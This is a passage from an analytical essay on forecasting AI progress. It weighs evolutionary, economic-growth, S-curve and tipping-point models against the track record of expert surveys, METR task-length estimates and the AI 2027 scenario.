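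Richard Neher, Colin Russell and Boris Shraiman made predictions using only the shape of the family tree, assuming that a fit lineage has many recent branches. Their predictions were useful in 16 of 19 years. But in 2021 Neher and different colleagues found that the best predictor of whether a mutation would take over was how common it already was, as one would expect without selection. They concluded that the earlier method had worked mainly because it picked strains close to the average of those circulating.

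These models predict only which existing strains will spread over the next year. The 2009 pandemic strain arose when influenza viruses in pigs exchanged genes, and a model of H3N2 clades could not have predicted it. A comparable forecast for AI would estimate which of today's AI models will gain users over the next year. Anyone could check that forecast against the outcome, but it would not predict what the next model will be able to do.

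### Hanson's growth modes

In a paper from 2000, Robin Hanson, Yudkowsky's opponent in the 2008 debate, described the growth of the world economy over two million years as a sequence of "modes", each with its own doubling time. Output doubled about every 224,000 years when people lived by hunting and gathering, every 909 years under farming, and every 6.3 years under industry. Growth became about 246 times faster with farming and another 144 times faster with industry. If a new mode brought a speed-up in the same range, output would double every 9 to 16 days.

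Hanson called the evidence for this weak, and two speed-ups are very little data. If their logarithms are random draws from a bell curve, the usual 95 percent prediction interval for the next doubling time runs from about 50 minutes to 12 years, which includes the possibility that growth slows down.

The estimate also depends on the 6.3-year doubling time for industry, which comes from the fitted curve. At its present growth rate, the world economy takes about 23 years to double. If 23 years is used instead, industry grew only 39 times as fast as farming, and the next doubling time would be between five weeks and seven months. The doubling time for hunting is even less certain, because it relies on guesses about how many people were alive.

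The pattern gives only a vague date. Output grew a few hundredfold, or about eight doublings, during each mode, so Hanson thought a new mode might appear within a century, whatever its cause. The takeoff growth equation includes a possible cause, since AI could replace human researchers, but a forecaster who accepts the equation can use it to estimate the speed-up without the historical pattern. The history is then mainly a reason not to dismiss very fast growth just because nobody alive has seen it.

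### Milestones on a logarithmic scale

The inventor Ray Kurzweil claims that change has accelerated throughout history. He plotted major events, from the origin of life to the personal computer, by how long ago each one happened and how much time passed before the next. On logarithmic scales, the points lie close to a straight line, and the gaps between events shrink towards the present. Kurzweil expects this acceleration to lead to a technological singularity in 2045. Bentley and O'Brien agree that technological change has been exponential over the past century, and wrote in 2012 that Kurzweil's predictions had proved "remarkably resilient".

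A straight line can appear on such a chart without any acceleration. Suppose someone picks events from a million, 100,000, 10,000, 1,000 and 100 years ago. The gaps between them are 900,000, 90,000, 9,000 and 900 years, so each is a tenth of the one before. Anyone who lists recent events in more detail will get roughly this result, so a chronicler in the year 1000 would have found history accelerating towards their own time.

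Bentley and O'Brien themselves cite an example when they defend logarithmic scales: John Sparks, who drew a one-page history of evolution and explained that he gave recent periods more space because they interest us most. Schmidhuber, the computer scientist who proposed the original Gödel machine, collected a similar series of events in 2006 and wondered whether its apparent convergence merely reflected how people allocate memory to the past.

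Kurzweil replies that his 15 lists come from different sources and agree. But people who live in the same era tend to share a bias towards recent events, so agreement between their lists doesn't remove the bias. The physicist Theodore Modis assembled 28 milestones from such lists, fitted an S-curve to them and concluded that change was near its peak. It is safer to use measurements that don't depend on anyone's choice of events, such as the number of calculations a dollar can buy. That number has grown exponentially for decades, but steady exponential growth gives no date for a singularity.

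### S-curves

Exponential growth in the real world eventually levels off, often in an S-shape. For the spread of a new technology, Bentley and O’Brien give the standard equation:

p = (μ + qF)(1 − F)

F is the share of potential users who have already adopted the technology, and p is the rate at which that share grows. The parameter μ (mu) represents independent adoption, and q, which is usually much larger, represents imitation of earlier adopters. Suppose μ is 0.01 and q is 0.4 per year. Adoption begins at 1 percentage point a year, because there is nobody to imitate. The rate reaches 10.5 points a year when half of potential users have adopted, and falls to 3.7 points when 90 percent have, because few people are left to adopt.

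Bentley and O'Brien stress that this equation describes how innovations spread, not how they are created, so it is little help in predicting whether invention will keep growing exponentially. It could help a forecaster predict how quickly companies will adopt a coding agent, but not when someone will build a better one. It can also mispredict adoption if a product becomes more useful as more people use it. Bentley and O'Brien give the example of mobile phones, which can remain a novelty for years and then spread abruptly once enough people have them.

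It is also hard to estimate where an S-curve will level off while it is still rising. Suppose two quantities start at 1 and initially double every year, one with a ceiling of 100 and the other with a ceiling of 1,000. After three years they have reached 7.5 and 7.9, a difference that few measurements could detect. After ten years they have reached 91 and 506.

In *Will the Technological Singularity Come Soon?*, Jin, Ni and colleagues (2025) tried to find the limit of AI progress. They counted notable AI systems from 1950 to 2023 and modelled the total as the sum of three S-curves, centred on about 1957, 1993 and 2024. They concluded that the current wave was growing fastest around 2024 and would fade between 2035 and 2040 without a theoretical breakthrough, so a singularity seemed unlikely in the foreseeable future.

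The three curves fit the data far better than a single exponential. But Jin and colleagues also tried a formula from finance in which growth speeds up towards a critical date, and it fitted almost equally well. The two models scored 168.6 and 168.9 on a measure that rewards accuracy and penalises extra parameters (lower is better). That difference is too small for a forecaster to choose between a plateau and accelerating growth.

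The condition about breakthroughs matters even more, because in the fit the second wave levels off after adding 63 systems, while the third has a ceiling of about 1,665. Someone who fitted the first two waves in 2005 could have described both correctly and still missed almost everything that followed. The count also gives every notable system the same weight, however capable it is.

It is too early to judge the main forecast, because the fitted curve still has notable systems appearing at more than 90 percent of the peak rate in late 2026. The rate falls by about two-thirds only by 2035. But the forecast for research papers on language already looks wrong. Jin and colleagues fitted a separate curve to these papers, which implied that the yearly number would peak around 2022 or 2023 and be roughly a quarter lower by 2025. Instead, researchers published many more after ChatGPT came out. Tests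 of AI ability, which the paper did not use, also show no slowdown since 2024.

### Warning signs

A forecaster who can't predict a tipping point from long-run trends might still see one approaching. Bentley and O'Brien list several early-warning signals from the study of ecosystems and climate. A system close to a tipping point may recover more slowly from disturbances, or recover at different speeds in different directions. Each measurement of the system may become more like the one before it, the measurements may vary more widely over time, or the system may flicker between two states.

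Several of these signs have the same cause, which is slow recovery from disturbances. Suppose a fraction a of any disturbance remains after each time step, and small random disturbances keep arriving. A disturbance halves in one step if a is 0.5, in about seven steps if a is 0.9, and in 69 if a is 0.99. Slow recovery makes each measurement resemble the last. It also lets disturbances pile up, so the variance of the measurements rises from 1.3 times that of the random disturbances when a is 0.5 to 5.3 times at 0.9 and 50 times at 0.99. In 2010 John Drake and Blaine Griffen reported gradually cutting the food supply of laboratory water fleas and finding such signs about eight generations before the populations began declining to extinction.

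Some AI researchers have looked for comparable signs inside a single model. In 2023 Neel Nanda and colleagues studied a small network that was learning clock arithmetic. The network first memorised its training examples and only much later, quite suddenly, began to answer new ones correctly. By working out how it did the calculation, they found quantities that had been changing steadily well before the jump. But they could choose what to measure only because they knew what the network was going to learn, and nobody knows that about the next large model.

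Applying the method to AI progress as a whole would be harder. The signals appear in systems that fluctuate around a steady state, but AI capabilities are rising. The method also needs many measurements, and companies release only a few leading models a year. And a feedback loop that gradually strengthens could speed up progress enormously without a tipping point in Bentley and O'Brien's strict sense, so the signals might never appear.

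Sarma and colleagues suggest simpler triggers for changing a forecast. They would reconsider long timelines if AI systems could complete several-week software projects on their own, or if AI substantially automated more than half of AI research. Forecasters could use such triggers to detect a change under way before it affected the economy, but not to predict when one will come.

### Can anyone list what comes next?

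Bentley and O'Brien think the pace of cultural change has increased over time, but they doubt that earlier stages can be used to predict the next one. They see nothing in the archaeological record that would have let anyone, at any point, predict how people would later store and manage information. Their three tipping points look like a sequence only in retrospect. For example, an observer near the end of the long period when stone tools barely changed would have had good reason to expect more hand axes.

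In 2012, the biologist Stuart Kauffman, with Giuseppe Longo and Maël Montévil, went further and argued that nobody can list in advance the functions that evolution might produce. The swim bladder, which lets a fish control its depth, probably evolved from the lungs of early fish. Once it existed, it also gave other organisms a new place to live. Similarly, nobody can list every possible use of a screwdriver, because the uses depend on situations that have not yet arisen. Calculating probabilities requires a list of possible outcomes. They conclude that if no such list can exist, there can be no law from which the future of life follows.

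Other biologists think evolution is more repetitive than this. *Evolution*, a 2010 paper that defends evolution's predictability, gives the example of the rotating tail that drives many microbes through water, which bacteria and archaea evolved independently. Both groups also adapted separately to near-boiling water and very salty water. If unrelated lineages keep arriving at the same solutions, a biologist can say something about what life elsewhere might look like. But this convergence provides little evidence about when those solutions will evolve.

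Kauffman's argument is a good reason to distrust detailed scenarios of what people will do with advanced AI. It is less of a problem for forecasts of pace, because a forecaster can measure progress without listing new functions. Wiser and his colleagues predicted average fitness without knowing which mutations would come next. The citrate case is difficult for a different reason, because biologists knew exactly which function might evolve and knew the flask contained citrate, but still couldn't predict when the function would evolve.

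### A good run so far

Human life has generally improved as technology has advanced, and many people take comfort from this different pattern. The idea of a "Darwinian honeymoon" is an objection to taking comfort from it. The idea is that growth in a competitive economy at first depends on the most useful agents, so they prosper, but the same growth later produces competitors that can replace them. If so, the dominant agents would do well right up until they lost their position.

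Railways increased the demand for horses in the nineteenth century, because people and goods still had to get to and from the stations. The United States had about 26 million horses and mules around 1915, but only about 3 million by 1960, after tractors and lorries had replaced them. Someone who looked only at the number of horses in 1910 would have seen a century of growth and had no reason to expect this decline.

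A long run of progress is evidence that humans will keep their position only if such a run would be less likely when they are about to be displaced. Suppose the chance that they will keep it is 50 percent before we consider the record, and that a long run of progress is 95 percent likely if they will. If the run is only 20 percent likely when they are about to be displaced, seeing it raises the chance that they will keep their position to 83 percent. If it is 90 percent likely in that case, as the honeymoon argument implies, the chance rises to only 51 percent.

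The argument is sound but limited, because it removes a reason for optimism without adding one for pessimism. It also depends on successors arising from the success of the agents they replace. That was true of tractors and probably would be of AI, but in nature species are often replaced after something else has weakened them, as an asteroid weakened the dinosaurs. Humans also have more influence over AI than horses had over tractors. The argument can't be used to predict a date, since a honeymoon could last ten years or a thousand.

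### The record of ordinary AI forecasts

Forecasters should compare evolutionary patterns with the methods they already use, which also have a mixed record. Jin and colleagues recall that in 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good thought a machine far beyond human intelligence was likely in the twentieth century, and that in 1996 Yudkowsky predicted the singularity would come in 2021. The science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge expected superhuman machines between 2005 and 2030, a period that has not quite ended.

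Surveys of researchers don't depend on one person's judgement, but their results are unstable. Sarma and colleagues report that in a 2023 survey, the median predicted date by which machines would outperform people at every task was 2047, 13 years earlier than in a survey the year before. The date for full automation of labour moved from 2164 to 2116. One year's news should rarely justify such large revisions if the earlier answers were carefully considered. Rewording a question can also change the answer by 10 to 15 years.

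Forecasts of particular test results are more useful as a track record because they can soon be checked against results. In 2021 the AI researcher Jacob Steinhardt commissioned professional forecasters to predict AI scores on competition mathematics problems. They expected the best AI to score about 13 percent by June 2022, and it scored 50 percent. In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, forecasters with strong track records (superforecasters) gave AI a 2.3 percent chance of a gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and AI specialists gave it 8.6 percent. Two companies' systems performed at gold-medal level in July 2025.

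Simple extrapolation has also underestimated recent AI progress. METR estimated that Claude 3.7 Sonnet could complete tasks about 60 minutes long half the time. At the earlier seven-month doubling time, a model released a year later would have reached about three and a quarter hours. METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, was about 12 hours. Individual estimates have wide margins of error, but the extrapolation missed by much more than the power law did in Lenski's experiment. Lenski's team kept the bacteria's environment constant for decades, whereas AI companies have been increasing their spending and changing their training methods.

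*AI 2027* made the opposite mistake. A self-assessment of its 2025 predictions, done in early 2026, found that the quantitative measures had advanced at roughly 65 percent of the scenario's pace. If everything else were delayed in proportion, the superhuman coder would arrive about a year later than the scenario's date of March 2027. A year's error matters to a government trying to prepare, but the scenario was still closer than most expert panels had been.

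Long-range forecasts can't yet be scored. In July 2026, the forecasting site Metaculus showed October 2032 as the expected date of the first general AI system. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026) gave medians of 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters, assuming AGI arrives before 2100. The institute's demanding definition of AGI accounts for some of the gap. The institute has also said that recent test results suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

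Sarma and colleagues say that the field has too few settled forecasts to show which methods are reliable, and they want researchers to compare models' predictions with outcomes as evidence comes in. Researchers could test evolutionary models this way too. For example, a forecaster could fit a model of cumulative culture to AI results up to a certain date and publish its prediction for the following year next to that of a simple trend. Wiser and colleagues tested their power law in much the same way, by fitting it to earlier generations and comparing its predictions with later ones. The test would need a measure on which AI still has plenty of room to improve. METR's measure no longer does, because its current tasks give unreliable results above 16 hours.
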